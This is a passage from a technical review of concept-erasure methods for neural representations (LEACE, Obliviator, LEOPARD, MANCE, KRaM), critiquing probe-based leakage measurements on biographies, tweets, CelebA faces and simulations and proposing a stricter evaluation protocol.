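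Akbari and colleagues argue that if an expressive network cannot fit even its training labels, the classes probably overlap. During erasure on the biographies, their five-layer network's training accuracy fell almost to chance. They caution that some probe could nearly always fit a finite sample in a high-dimensional space, so the argument depends on choosing a probe with a reasonable level of flexibility. Low training accuracy can also result from poor optimisation, which made their networks fail on the simplified eraser. A low score is therefore a useful reason to check the training, but it adds little evidence when held-out accuracy is already at chance.

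Held-out accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a probe may rely on features that merely correlate with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this is likely even when the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy.

For instance, let the first coordinate encode gender and the second a feature related to occupation. Most women are at (1, 1) and a few at (3, −1), while men are at the mirror-image points (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate always identifies gender, and a probe that uses it alone has a boundary at distance 1 from the nearest points. Adding the two coordinates increases that distance to 1.41, so a linear support vector machine, which maximizes this distance, gives them equal weight. Removing the direction this probe uses damages the occupation feature, yet gender can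 still be identified for the people at (3, −1) and (−3, 1).

For this reason, Kumar, Tan and Sharma warn against erasers that use a probe as a stand-in for the concept. They found that such methods can fail to remove the concept and, in the worst case, destroy every feature useful for the task.

Their objection does not support a claim of independence, though, because if a probe infers gender from occupation, the vectors still depend on gender. Researchers can train and test probes within a single occupation to find out whether the vectors reveal gender beyond what occupation reveals. Relying on correlated features can also hide leakage. A probe that learned to use occupation may score at chance on a test set where gender is balanced within each occupation, even though another probe could read gender directly.

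### How much a small test set can establish

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n test examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). *MANCE* tests on 2,400 examples for each text setting and 300 for each image setting, so the standard errors near 50% accuracy are about 1 and 2.9 percentage points. For text, it counts a concept as reduced to chance if the probe's accuracy is within 0.5 points of the majority-class baseline. That margin is 12 of the 2,400 text examples, and with 300 images it would allow a difference of only one.

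If a probe's true accuracy were exactly 50%, its measured accuracy on 2,400 examples would fall within half a percentage point of 50% only about 38% of the time. But a probe that learned nothing and always predicts the majority class would match the baseline exactly. The half-point rule therefore cannot distinguish successful erasure from a probe that failed to train.

A more useful calculation gives the upper limit on leakage that a test can establish. The last column below shows the smallest limit, at 95% confidence, that a test would have an 80% chance of establishing when the concept is balanced and the probe has no real advantage.

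| Test examples | Standard error (points) | Limit on leakage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 2,400 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 99,335 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

The last row uses the size of the original Bias in Bios test set. Researchers would need about 62,000 test examples to establish a limit of half a point, and that limit would apply only to the probe they tested.

### Choosing the result after seeing the test data

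Many erasers work in steps, and researchers have to decide which step to report. *MANCE* evaluates each step on the test data. For each utility budget (the largest allowed loss of accuracy on other tasks), it reports the step whose leakage is closest to zero. It uses the validation data only to stop the probes' training early. So, as described, *MANCE* uses the test data both to choose the step and to score it.

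If the probe's true leakage were 2 points at every step, a single measurement on 2,400 examples would fall within half a point of chance about 6% of the time. With ten independent measurements, the odds that at least one would do so are nearly even. The paper's eraser runs for 60 rounds, but these provide far fewer than 60 independent measurements because successive rounds differ little and share the same test examples. Still, the rule gives an iterative method many opportunities and a single-step method such as LEACE only one. Selection could hide a point or two of leakage, but not explain the gaps of ten points or more between some methods.

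Simai and colleagues have a similar problem with random seeds. They train each eraser with five seeds and report the one with the highest score, calculated as utility accuracy minus concept accuracy. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five will be about 1.2 points above average. They tuned their settings on validation data. Choosing the seed on that data too would be reasonable if they then measured the chosen eraser's leakage on separate test data. Choosing it on the test data would make the reported trade-off look too good.

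Simai and colleagues say that they follow the Obliviator protocol for every method, but Akbari and colleagues did the opposite and reported their lowest trade-off curve. (Their paper mentions five runs in one place and three in another.) Under the same assumption, the lowest of three runs would be about 0.8 points below average, so the same eraser's totals could differ by 2 points between the two conventions. Simai and colleagues applied their rule to all methods, so it affects the ranking less than the absolute scores, though methods that vary more between seeds benefit more.

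Taking the highest leakage over several probes biases the estimate upward, by up to about 1.5 standard errors for ten independent scores. This is the safer direction for an error because it makes a claim of erasure harder to support, but it also means that a small excess over chance may be only noise.

### A protocol that would make a claim credible

The following steps would address these problems:

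1. **Separate the data.** Researchers should train the eraser on one part of the data and divide the rest into probe-training, validation and test sets. They should choose the seed, settings and stopping step on validation data, use the test set once, and report the spread across all seeds.
2. **Vary the probes.** The set should include logistic regression, neural networks of several depths and learning rates, support vector machines with narrow and wide kernels, nearest neighbours and tree ensembles. At least one network should be larger, and train for longer, than any network the eraser trained against.
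3. **Transform the vectors.** Each probe should see the erased vectors as they are, again with every coordinate rescaled to the same spread, and again after compression. Rescaling and compression can make the concept easier to learn.
4. **Plant a known signal.** For a balanced concept, researchers can add a coordinate that matches the label for 52% of people, then repeat the test with two coordinates whose product matches it for 52%. If the probes miss these signals, their failure on the real vectors is weak evidence.
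5. **Shuffle the labels.** Repeating the whole procedure on 99 shuffled sets of labels shows how high the best probe scores by luck. Comparing the true result with these scores accounts for the number of probes tried.
6. **Set the limit in advance.** Researchers should state how much leakage they will tolerate and collect enough test examples to check it. They should then report accuracy and logarithmic loss for increasing numbers of training labels.

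A team that completed these steps could claim, for example, that after training on 100,000 labelled vectors, none of its probes beat chance by more than half a percentage point, at 95% confidence. Other researchers could then test that claim with a new probe or more labelled vectors.

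## What do fresh probes recover from text representations?

Most of the 2025 and 2026 evidence on text comes from four erasers: Obliviator, the conditional autoencoder, a projection method called LEOPARD, and MANCE. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, each of the first three can reduce a fresh probe's accuracy on gender to within about 2.5 points of chance. But they lose very different amounts of occupation accuracy in doing so, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments.

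### Discarding dimensions until the classes match

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, built LEOPARD around one of the simplest maps with no inverse, an orthogonal projection. It keeps r directions of the representation space and discards everything along the others:

Z = UUᵀX.

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors. Training adjusts them to shrink the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the classes, a kernel distance closely related to HSIC, and penalizes them when they stop being perpendicular. LEOPARD sums five Gaussian kernels, with bandwidths from one eighth to twice the typical distance between vectors, which gives it some protection against fine-grained dependence. In the earlier example of striped classes, a kernel with the median bandwidth gives a squared discrepancy of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, but LEOPARD's narrowest kernel would give about 0.05.

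Lowering this distance did not reliably remove the difference between the class averages, so the two researchers also tested a cascaded version, which applies a LEACE projection first. They trained scikit-learn's neural networks on the projected vectors and averaged five runs:

| Version | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy (chance 53.5%) | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT vectors | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
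| Standard | 10 | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| Cascaded | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

The near-chance result depends on keeping only 50 of 768 dimensions. Going from 150 dimensions to 50 lowered gender accuracy by another 1.8 points and occupation accuracy by 11.4 points. A projection can only keep or drop a direction, so dropping one that carries information about both gender and occupation removes both.

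Race was harder to erase this way. On a balanced set of tweets, probes still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy after the cascaded version with 15 dimensions was applied, while sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. The nonlinear erasers FaRM and KRaM both reduced race accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that linear projections are limited when a model encodes a concept nonlinearly.

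Even the 54.1% for gender does not indicate independence. A classifier trained on the same 50-dimensional vectors predicted occupations at different rates for women and men, and the gaps added up to 0.29 over the 28 occupations. If the vectors were independent of gender, sampling noise would produce a total of at most about 0.03. The gaps imply that the vectors held at least 0.015 bits of information about gender.

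The probe may also have been too weak. This team measured a leak of 2.9 points from KRaM on the biographies, but when Akbari and colleagues took the best of ten probes, every earlier method they tested, including KRaM, leaked about 8 points or more. Each team trained its own copy of KRaM, so the probes may not explain the whole difference, but ten stronger probes might well recover more than 0.6 points from LEOPARD's output.

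The team also reports description length, treating a longer code for the labels as a sign of better erasure. For the tweets, the codes after erasure were 309 to 336 kilobits long. But the dataset has about 176,000 tweets with balanced labels, so sending the labels without a probe would take only about 176 kilobits. Either the probes were confidently wrong about many labels, or the total includes the bits needed to describe their weights. Either way, a longer code doesn't show that less information remains.

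### Erasing until the probe fails

A projection removes whole directions, but a nonlinear eraser can bend the space and merge vectors more selectively. Akbari and colleagues ran Obliviator in rounds until their strongest probe was close to chance on the biographies and both sets of tweets. They plotted concept and task accuracy after each round, which shows how much task accuracy was lost as more of the concept was erased.

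When Obliviator received the task labels during erasure, it erased race from the tweets with little loss of accuracy on sentiment or mentions. Without those labels, on vectors from a frozen BERT, the loss was more noticeable. Obliviator then has to preserve information about the original vectors in general, so it can keep stronger signals but lose a weak one, such as whether a tweet mentions someone.

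The results also varied by language model. On the biographies, GPT-2's results were close to BERT's, while LLaMA's vectors lost less occupation accuracy. For DeepSeek, with occupation labels, Akbari and colleagues describe the loss as mild even when erasure was complete. They suggest that more capable models separate gender from occupation more cleanly, and that the trade-off reflects what a model has learned and may not reflect a real link between the two. The dataset does contain a real link, because women and men in it have different occupations. By the earlier estimate, that link limits occupation accuracy to about 87% when the vectors are independent of gender, so it cannot explain losses that leave accuracy well below 80%.

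Simai and colleagues ran Obliviator themselves and compared it with their conditional autoencoder at similar levels of gender accuracy. Chance is 53.7%, and the ranges for Obliviator cover its results with and without occupation labels:

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | About 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | About 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
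| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | About 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | About 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

Although the autoencoder was trained without occupation labels, it preserved more occupation accuracy than either version of Obliviator on all four models. The team attributes this to using reconstruction, instead of HSIC, to preserve information.

The rows are less comparable with one another because erasure stopped at different levels of leakage. LLaMA has the highest occupation accuracy, at 81%, but a probe could still beat chance on gender by 9.3 points. LLaMA's erased vectors held at least 0.025 bits about gender, and BERT's held at least 0.0015. LLaMA's higher accuracy therefore does not show that erasing gender from it sacrifices less occupation accuracy.

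On DIAL-Mention, the autoencoder matched the version of Obliviator that used task labels, and on DIAL-Sentiment it kept more accuracy when leakage was low. These comparisons use only the five-layer network. The nearest-neighbour probe's lead of about 7 points on DIAL-Mention implies that the erased vectors held at least 0.014 bits of information about race.

### Editing along the directions in which real data vary

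MANCE, short for manifold-aware concept erasure, edits each vector to defeat a network trained to predict the concept, without trying to minimise any measure of dependence. *MANCE* assumes that the vectors a language model produces for real text lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Its distinctive feature is that it restricts edits to stay close to this surface, which should damage less of the other information in the vector.

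Each round works as follows:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of the current vector x among the original, unedited vectors. Principal component analysis gives the directions in which these neighbours vary most, and the leading ones become the columns of a matrix B.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's prediction at x, which is the direction that changes the prediction fastest, and scale it to length 1. Call it u.
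3. Keep only the part of u that lies along the neighbours' directions, and give more weight to directions in which the neighbours are more spread out:

   d = B diag(σ) Bᵀu,

   where σ lists the spread along each direction. Scale d to length 1 and call the result v.
4. Move the vector along v:

   x′ = x − λ(x·v)v.

The multiplier λ is usually just large enough to move x by a tenth of its average distance to its neighbours. The eraser needs concept labels only to train the network. It can edit a new vector without them, but it needs the stored original vectors to find that vector's neighbours.

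The formula resembles the removal of one component in INLP, and with λ = 1 it would set the component x·v to zero. But the average λ across the text experiments was about 29, so a typical edit pushes that component well past zero.

An invented one-dimensional example shows how this can erase a concept. Women start with positive values and men with negative ones, and each edit moves a value one unit towards zero, even if it crosses to the other side. A woman at 2.7 moves to 1.7, 0.7 and −0.3. A man at −1.3 moves to −0.3, 0.7 and −0.3. After three rounds they have the same value, so it no longer distinguishes her from him. Any method that erases a separable concept must merge some values in this way. But the rule doesn't ensure that women and men land on each value equally often, so MANCE relies on the retrained network to detect where they don't.

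Two variants apply simpler erasers before the 60 rounds. MANCE+ applies LEACE, which equalises the class averages. MANCE++ also removes the two directions in which the class variances differ most.

### Thirteen models under a utility budget

*MANCE* tests these erasers on 13 language models with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters, using vectors from the middle layer of each. It erases three concepts and checks a different task for each one:

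- For gender in the biographies, the other task is occupation.
- For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it is answer preference.
- For safety, which comes from human labels on pairs of chatbot responses, it is which response people found more helpful.

This gives 39 settings. The table gives the average leakage, in points, at the best step within each utility budget:

| Eraser | 1-point budget | 3-point budget | 5-point budget | 10-point budget |
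|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 13.6 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each average leaves out the settings where an eraser had no step within the budget. With a 1-point budget, MANCE++ stayed within it in 33 of the 39 settings, so its 1.6-point average excludes six settings that were probably among the hardest.

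After LEACE, leakage averaged 13.3 points for sycophancy, 20.4 for gender and 22.2 for safety. In the worst case for sycophancy, a probe on Mistral-7B was still right 92.0% of the time, with chance at 55.1%. Removing the two directions of unequal variance reduced the average leakage for sycophancy to 0.3 points, so nearly all the information the probe had used was in the means and variances. The same step left 14.8 points for gender and 11.5 for safety, so the vectors also contain more complicated patterns related to those concepts.

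The two leading methods differed most on gender. With a 5-point budget, MANCE++ brought the probe to chance on 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator on none, but with a 1-point budget MANCE++ did so on only three. The choice of budget can also reverse the ranking. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, MANCE++ left 21.5 points of gender leakage at the 1-point budget, more than Obliviator's 13.5, but only 0.8 points at the 3-point budget.

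*MANCE* attributes the low leakage to the restriction on edits. A version that followed the full gradient without the restriction leaked 5.7 to 10.0 points, and even with a 10-point budget it had a valid step in only 33 settings. However, this version used the average multiplier, 29.31, for every vector, whereas the restricted version uses smaller multipliers for vectors with larger components so that all vectors move the same distance. With a fixed multiplier, a vector whose component is ten times larger moves ten times as far, so some of the damage may come from oversized steps.

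### Conflicting counts and a probe that missed gender

The paper gives two incompatible counts of how often Obliviator stayed within the budget. In the main comparison, shown above, it does so in all 39 settings at every budget, with 13 to 17 of them at chance. In the table that tests whether running MANCE after another eraser reduces leakage, Obliviator stays within budget in only 13 settings at budgets of 1, 3 and 5 points and in 19 at 10 points, always with zero leakage.

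If the smaller count is right, Obliviator erases completely wherever it stays within budget and has no valid result elsewhere. If the larger count is right, it has a valid result in every setting, but the 26 settings that did not reach chance at the 1-point budget leaked about 6.5 points on average. The breakdown by model supports the larger count. It lists 24.6 points of leakage for gender on Mistral-7B at the 1-point budget, which would be impossible if Obliviator had no valid step there.

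The zeros for MANCE++ should also be read with caution, because the same kind of probe missed gender elsewhere in the paper. After LEACE, it scored 53.9% on Gemma-3-12B, exactly the share of the larger class. Removing two more directions raised the score to 60.6%. That removal is a function of LEACE's output, so it can't have added information about gender. The first probe therefore failed to detect at least 6.7 points of leakage, and the paper's scoring would have counted its result as complete erasure.

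With the 5-point budget, the gender probe's accuracy on MANCE++ vectors matched the share of the larger class to a tenth of a point on at least ten of the 13 models. A probe that had failed to train would produce the same result.

For the safety concept, the budget may have been ineffective. MANCE++ changed the helpfulness classifier's accuracy by 0.0 points on ten of the 13 models, even though the evaluation trained a new classifier on the edited vectors. A classifier that learned anything from the vectors would be unlikely to match the earlier accuracy so exactly. If it chose the more common answer both before and after erasure, damage to the vectors could not have used up the budget.

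### How one eraser can both succeed and leak

Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator fully erases gender, while *MANCE* finds that, with a 5-point budget, Obliviator does not reduce gender prediction to chance on any of the 13 models. Both results can be correct because they measure different stages of erasure. Akbari and colleagues continue erasing until the probe fails, then measure the remaining occupation accuracy. *MANCE* instead uses the budget to set how much accuracy must remain, then measures how well a probe can still recover gender within that limit.

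The figures for BERT make this concrete. The table takes the settings reported by the erasers' own developers or, for Obliviator, by Simai and colleagues, and works out which of the four budgets in *MANCE* each would have met:

| Eraser on BERT's biography vectors | Gender leakage (points) | Occupation accuracy lost (points) | Smallest budget met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, weaker setting | 2.3 | 6.5 | 10 points |
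| Autoencoder, stronger setting | 1.0 | 8.2 | 10 points |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 2.4 | 14.5 | None |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | 2.3 | 19.5 | None |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | 2.3 | 24.5 | None |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 0.6 | 25.9 | None |

No row would meet a 5-point budget. To meet it, each eraser would need a gentler setting or an earlier round, where gender is easier to read. Someone might still choose one of these rows if hiding gender matters more to them than having a working occupation classifier.

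Obliviator probably also looked worse in *MANCE* because it had only 7,200 vectors to learn from in each setting, and a smaller sample makes its estimate of dependence noisier. Simai and colleagues trained it in batches of 16,384 vectors, more than twice that number.

A budget also favours methods that take many small steps. MANCE produces 60 slightly different versions of the vectors, so one is likely to fall just inside the limit. Obliviator re-encodes every vector in each round, so a single round may take the accuracy loss from small to over budget. For gender on Mistral-7B, its leakage was 24.6 points at all four budgets, so raising the permitted loss tenfold did not allow a round with less leakage.

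Even so, aiming at independence doesn't necessarily give a method an advantage under a budget. The guarantee applies only once independence is reached, and a budget usually stops erasure before then. The leakage at that point depends on which information the method removed first. MANCE makes small edits that target whatever signal its network can currently detect, so it can remove much of that signal before the other task suffers. By the same stage, Obliviator may have removed more of the fine-grained dependence and still leave more for a small neural network to detect. *MANCE* measured leakage only with such networks, so the method's lead might shrink or disappear if leakage were measured with nearest neighbours or a support vector machine.

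## Do images, speech and synthetic data give the same answer?

In experiments on images and simulated data, as in those on text, erasure mainly damages content that correlates with the concept. These experiments do not show whether concepts are easier to erase from images than from text, because they also differ in sample size, in the other tasks tested, and in how common each concept is. There are good reasons to expect erasure to be harder for speech, but the erasure experiments covered here do not test this.

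### Forty facial attributes

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels for each face, such as Male, Smiling and Wearing Lipstick. *MANCE* uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to turn each photograph into 768 numbers. It then erases one attribute at a time, using 1,200 images to train the eraser and 300 to test it.

The paper measures utility by the average accuracy on five other attributes, called controls. It does this for each erased attribute once with the five controls that correlate with it least and once with the five that correlate with it most. That gives 80 settings but only 40 erased attributes.

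With a 3-point utility budget and weakly correlated controls, Obliviator had a valid step for 29 of the 40 attributes and MANCE++ for all 40. With strongly correlated controls, the counts fell to 15 and 34. (The main text of *MANCE* attaches two sets of counts to this one budget, but its results for individual attributes confirm these figures and show that the other set belongs to the 1-point budget.)

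An eraser can stay within budget by changing almost nothing, so it is more useful to count the attributes that each method brought within half a point of chance:

| Eraser | Weak controls, 1-point budget | Weak controls, 3-point budget | Strong controls, 1-point budget | Strong controls, 3-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 16 or fewer (15) | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| INLP | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
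| IGBP | 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Obliviator | 15 | 29 | 2 | 15 |
| MANCE | 32 | 35 | 23 | 30 |
| MANCE++ | 35 | 39 | 15 | 28 |

IGBP, a method from 2023, repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the vectors toward its decision boundary. On average, IGBP and the linear methods LEACE and INLP left 4 to 7 points of leakage. But INLP brought more attributes to chance than any other method in the table when the budget was 1 point and the controls were strongly correlated.

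INLP's success on 26 attributes is probably due more to the attributes, many of which are rare, than to INLP. Few of the faces are bald, for example, so "not bald" usually remains the best guess, and accuracy can stay at chance even when a vector contains some information about baldness. INLP's leakage averaged 15.7 points on the other 14 attributes, which include Male, Smiling and Heavy Makeup.

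### Why nobody can erase Male and keep lipstick

Male has a correlation of about 0.80 with Wearing Lipstick, the strongest of its five correlated controls. The others are Heavy Makeup, No Beard, Attractive and 5 o'Clock Shadow. The table gives the leakage for Male, in points, with a 3-point budget:

| Eraser | Weak controls | Strong controls |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| INLP | 36.3 | 36.3 |
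| IGBP | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Obliviator | 0.0 | No valid step |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37.3 |

With strong controls, MANCE++ stayed within budget only at a step where a probe could read Male as well as it could after LEACE. Obliviator had no step within budget. Counting attributes within budget therefore scores MANCE++ as a success and Obliviator as a failure, although neither erased Male while preserving the controls.

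If half the faces are male and half wear lipstick, a correlation of 0.80 means that 90% of the women and 10% of the men wear it. These proportions match the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, so no representation independent of Male can support more than 60% accuracy on lipstick.

Even after LEACE had erased lipstick, a probe beat chance by 40 points. Chance for a yes-or-no attribute is at least 50%, so a probe can predict lipstick from the untouched vectors with at least 90% accuracy. Independence from Male would limit that accuracy to 60%, a loss of at least 30 points, which would lower the average over the five controls by at least 6 points. This limit assumes that men and lipstick wearers each make up half the data, which is not exactly true, but even a limit of 70% would lower the average by at least 4 points. So no eraser could make these vectors independent of Male and stay within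 the 3-point budget unless accuracy on the other controls rose.

The weak controls for Male, such as Narrow Eyes and Pale Skin, create no such conflict. Their correlations with Male are at most 0.10, so independence barely limits how well a classifier can predict them. But they reveal little about what erasure destroyed. Both Obliviator and MANCE++ could have passed these controls even after removing most of the information about lipstick and makeup. *MANCE* acknowledges that even an eraser that destroyed the whole representation could pass a test with weak controls. This would happen if the control classifiers did little better than guessing the most common answer before erasure.

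The budgets are also hard to apply precisely with so few images. Testing five controls on 300 images gives 1,500 answers, so a 1-point budget allows a net loss of only 15 correct answers. With a 3-point budget, Obliviator had a valid step for Eyeglasses and three other attributes only when the controls were strongly correlated. Strong correlation should make the test harder, so chance variation may explain this result.

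### How an average can hide the hardest attributes

As with text, the averages in *MANCE* leave out attributes for which a method has no valid step. One baseline, LEACE followed by removal of the two directions of most unequal variance, edits the vectors only once, so its leakage for each attribute is the same at every budget. With strong controls, its average still changes:

| Utility budget | Attributes within budget | Average leakage (points) |
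|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 12 | 0.5 |
| 3 points | 34 | 4.0 |
| 5 points | 39 | 4.7 |
| 10 points | 40 | 5.1 |

This baseline looks ten times better under the tightest budget than under the loosest one because the tightest budget excludes attributes such as Male and Smiling, which are hard to erase without damaging the controls.

The same selection explains much of Obliviator's apparent lead over INLP. With strong controls and a 3-point budget, Obliviator's leakage averaged 0.0 points over 15 attributes, while INLP's averaged 5.6 over all 40. On those 15 attributes, INLP averaged 0.9 points. *MANCE* notes that Obliviator's average covers only the easier attributes.

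Scores below chance also cancel scores above it in the averages. With weak controls and a 5-point budget, Obliviator's average was −0.4 points, but for the Attractive label the probe scored 12 points below chance. About half of CelebA faces have that label, so reversing the probe's answers would make it right about 60% of the time. On 300 images, 12 points is about four standard errors, so the vectors probably still depended on the attribute. One possible explanation is that the eraser overfitted its 1,200 training images and changed new faces differently.

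### Makeup and coloured digits

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested KRaM on CelebA in 2023. They erased the concept of makeup, and the task was to predict whether a face was labeled Attractive. Erasure lowered a probe's accuracy on makeup from 85.7% to 69.6%. Always guessing "no heavy makeup" would be right for roughly 60% of the faces, so nearly ten points of leakage probably remained.

The task predictions also continued to depend on makeup. The demographic parity gap between faces with and without makeup fell from 0.94 to 0.54, but independence would have brought it close to zero.

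Their second image experiment used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The colour had a correlation of 0.8 with the digit in the training images but none in the test images. Erasing the background colour raised digit accuracy on the test images from 79.9% to 87.1%.

The improvement on digits shows that removing correlated information can help a task when the correlation does not hold in new data. For lipstick and Male, the correlation is the same in training and testing, so a classifier that can no longer use it becomes less accurate. But the improvement on digits does not prove independence, because a digit classifier can stop relying on colour even if another probe could still detect it.

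### A simulation with a known generator

In real data, nobody knows exactly what an ideal eraser should keep. In the simulation by Simai and colleagues, described earlier, the three original random numbers, U₀, U₁ and U₂, are known. The team controlled how closely the class depended on U₀ by computing a score,

s = αU₀ + √(1 − α²) ε,

where ε is random noise. The quarter of the scores in which an example fell set its class, so the class is unrelated to U₀ when α is 0 and fully determined by it when α is 1.

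Each vector contained the three original numbers, a four-number code for the class, and nine outputs of a fixed random neural network that combined the original numbers and the code. The team trained a new eraser for each of nine values of α, using 6,000 examples for training and 2,000 for testing. Each eraser compressed the vectors to four numbers.

The accuracy of fresh probes stayed near the 25% chance level throughout, but U₀ became harder to recover as α rose. Because we know the generator, we can calculate how much of that loss was unavoidable.

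If Z is independent of the class, the best prediction of U₀ from Z is the average, over the four classes, of the predictions one would make from Z and the class together. That average varies most when Z matches U₀ values across classes by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. This limits the share of U₀'s variance that Z can explain to just under 80% at α = 0.5 and about 11% at α = 1. Even a good eraser should therefore show falling utility, so the fall does not by itself indicate a flaw in the method.

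The simulation also reveals damage that a probe would miss. The team used the decoder to convert each vector to a different class, then compared the result with the vector the generator would have produced for that class. At every value of α, a classifier assigned all the converted vectors to the new class, but their average squared error rose from 0.011 at α = 0 to 0.206 at α = 1. This error can't be measured with real data because the correct vector is unknown.

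Erasing the class in the simulation is much easier than erasing a concept from a language model's vectors. When α is 0, an eraser could keep the first three coordinates and discard the rest, which would remove the class perfectly and preserve everything else. Real representations rarely separate a concept from other content so neatly.

The erased vectors also have only four coordinates, compared with 512 in the team's text experiments. Under the earlier worst-case formula, with smoothness s = 2, increasing the sample from a thousand to a million examples would lower the smallest detectable difference tenfold in four dimensions, but by only 5% in 512. A dependence score is therefore far more likely to detect remaining differences in the simulation. The result supports the claim that the eraser handles correlation well when the structure is simple and data are plentiful, but it does not show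 that it can find an unknown structure in hundreds of dimensions.

Even here, the test could easily miss leakage of 1 or 2 points, because the standard error at chance accuracy (25%) is about 1 point with 2,000 test examples.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used another simulation to test the erasure of a continuous concept. After KRaM, a probe's mean squared error in predicting the concept rose from 0.006 to 0.109, compared with 0.174 for random vectors. A probe can overfit the noise in random vectors and do worse than a constant guess, so the right baseline is the concept's variance, which is the error of the best constant prediction. An error below the variance would indicate leakage.

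### Speaker identity has many more classes

Speaker anonymisation alters a recording so that people can still understand the words but cannot tell who is speaking. One test runs an existing speaker recogniser on the altered recordings, but a recogniser trained on ordinary speech may fail only because the altered voices are unfamiliar. A better-informed attacker would anonymise a large set of labelled recordings and retrain the recogniser on them. This retraining corresponds to training a fresh probe after erasure, so the test is much closer to what a claim of independence requires.

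A binary attribute carries at most 1 bit of information, but speaker identity carries about 10 bits when there are 1,000 equally common speakers. If the original representation identifies every speaker, independence requires discarding at least that much. Each erased vector must also be equally likely for all 1,000 speakers. In practice, the system has to protect people who were absent from its training data, whereas a gender eraser is normally trained on examples of both classes.

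Accuracy can make the remaining leakage look tiny. Suppose the erased recordings reveal only which half of the 1,000 speakers a person belongs to, which is one bit of information. The best attacker can then name the speaker 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

That bit would be easier to detect in a verification test, where an attacker hears two recordings and decides whether they come from the same person. Two recordings of one speaker always come from the same half, while recordings of different speakers do so about half the time. If the attacker accepts a random two thirds of the pairs from the same half and rejects all other pairs, they wrongly reject a third of the same-speaker pairs and wrongly accept about a third of the different-speaker pairs. The equal error rate, where these two rates match, is therefore about 33%, clearly below the 50% expected if the recordings revealed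 nothing.

This example also shows why an equal error rate cannot be compared directly with gender accuracy. The first test compares pairs of recordings while the second classifies a single vector, so a drop in equal error rate from 50% to 33% is not necessarily as serious as a probe that identifies gender 67% of the time.

### Which differences the experiments can support

CelebA and the simulation both show that achieving independence also removes content correlated with the erased attribute, as the theory requires. This is the clearest conclusion across the datasets. The simulation changes the correlation in the data, while CelebA allows a direct comparison because the images and the erased attribute stay the same and only the controls change. The CelebA results also show that changing the controls can reverse the ranking of two erasers, even though the information about the erased attribute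 is the same.

The evidence does not support a general ranking of images and text. With a 3-point budget and weak controls, LEACE left an average of 6.4 points of leakage on CelebA images and 18.6 points across the text settings in *MANCE*. But the order reverses for the most similar concepts, with 37.3 points left for Male in the images and an average of 20.4 for gender in the biographies. The low average for images partly reflects the many rare attributes on which a probe cannot easily beat the majority guess.

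These experiments also do not isolate the effect of class overlap. In the simulation, every vector contains an exact code for its class, so the classes do not overlap at any value of α. In CelebA, attributes differ in overlap, frequency and correlation at the same time, so we cannot infer from a low score for Bald and a high score for Male which of these differences mattered.

Sample size affects both how well the erasers perform and how strong the evidence is. The image probes were trained on 1,200 vectors, while the probes in *MANCE*'s text experiments were trained on 7,200. A probe trained on fewer examples is more likely to miss a complicated pattern, and a test on 300 images cannot rule out several points of leakage. MANCE++'s chance-level results on 39 of the 40 attributes are therefore weaker evidence of independence than the same scores would be on a dataset the size of Bias in Bios.

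## Can the concept return even when independence holds?

The proof that no probe can recover a concept independent of the erased vector assumes that the probe uses no other relevant information and is applied to the population in which independence holds. If either assumption fails, the concept can become recoverable again even though the eraser worked perfectly.

Two coins are enough to show this. Let C be the concept and Y another fact about the same person. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are independent of each other. The eraser returns

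Z = C XOR Y,

which is 0 when C and Y are equal and 1 when they differ. Whatever the value of C, Z is 0 half the time, so Z is independent of C and no probe on Z can beat 50%. In the XOR pattern that defeats linear erasers, the vector contains both pieces and a nonlinear probe can combine them. Here it contains only one.

### Knowing one more fact

Anyone who also knows Y can calculate C = Z XOR Y and will always be right. Y reveals nothing about C by itself, so the whole bit comes from the combination:

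I(Z,Y;C) = I(Y;C) + I(Z;C|Y) = 0 + 1.

The data processing inequality still holds, but it limits only what someone can compute from Z alone.

This kind of side information is common. A recruiter who receives an erased vector usually knows the applicant's occupation too. If C is gender and Y separates nurses from surgeons, Z groups female nurses with male surgeons and male nurses with female surgeons, so a recruiter who knows the occupation can infer the gender from Z.

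To prevent this, Z must be independent of C among people with the same value of Y, so that I(Z;C|Y) = 0. In the coin example, an eraser can meet this condition without keeping less information about the original pair. If it returned Y itself, its output would still be independent of C and still keep one bit about the pair, but the recruiter would learn nothing new from it.

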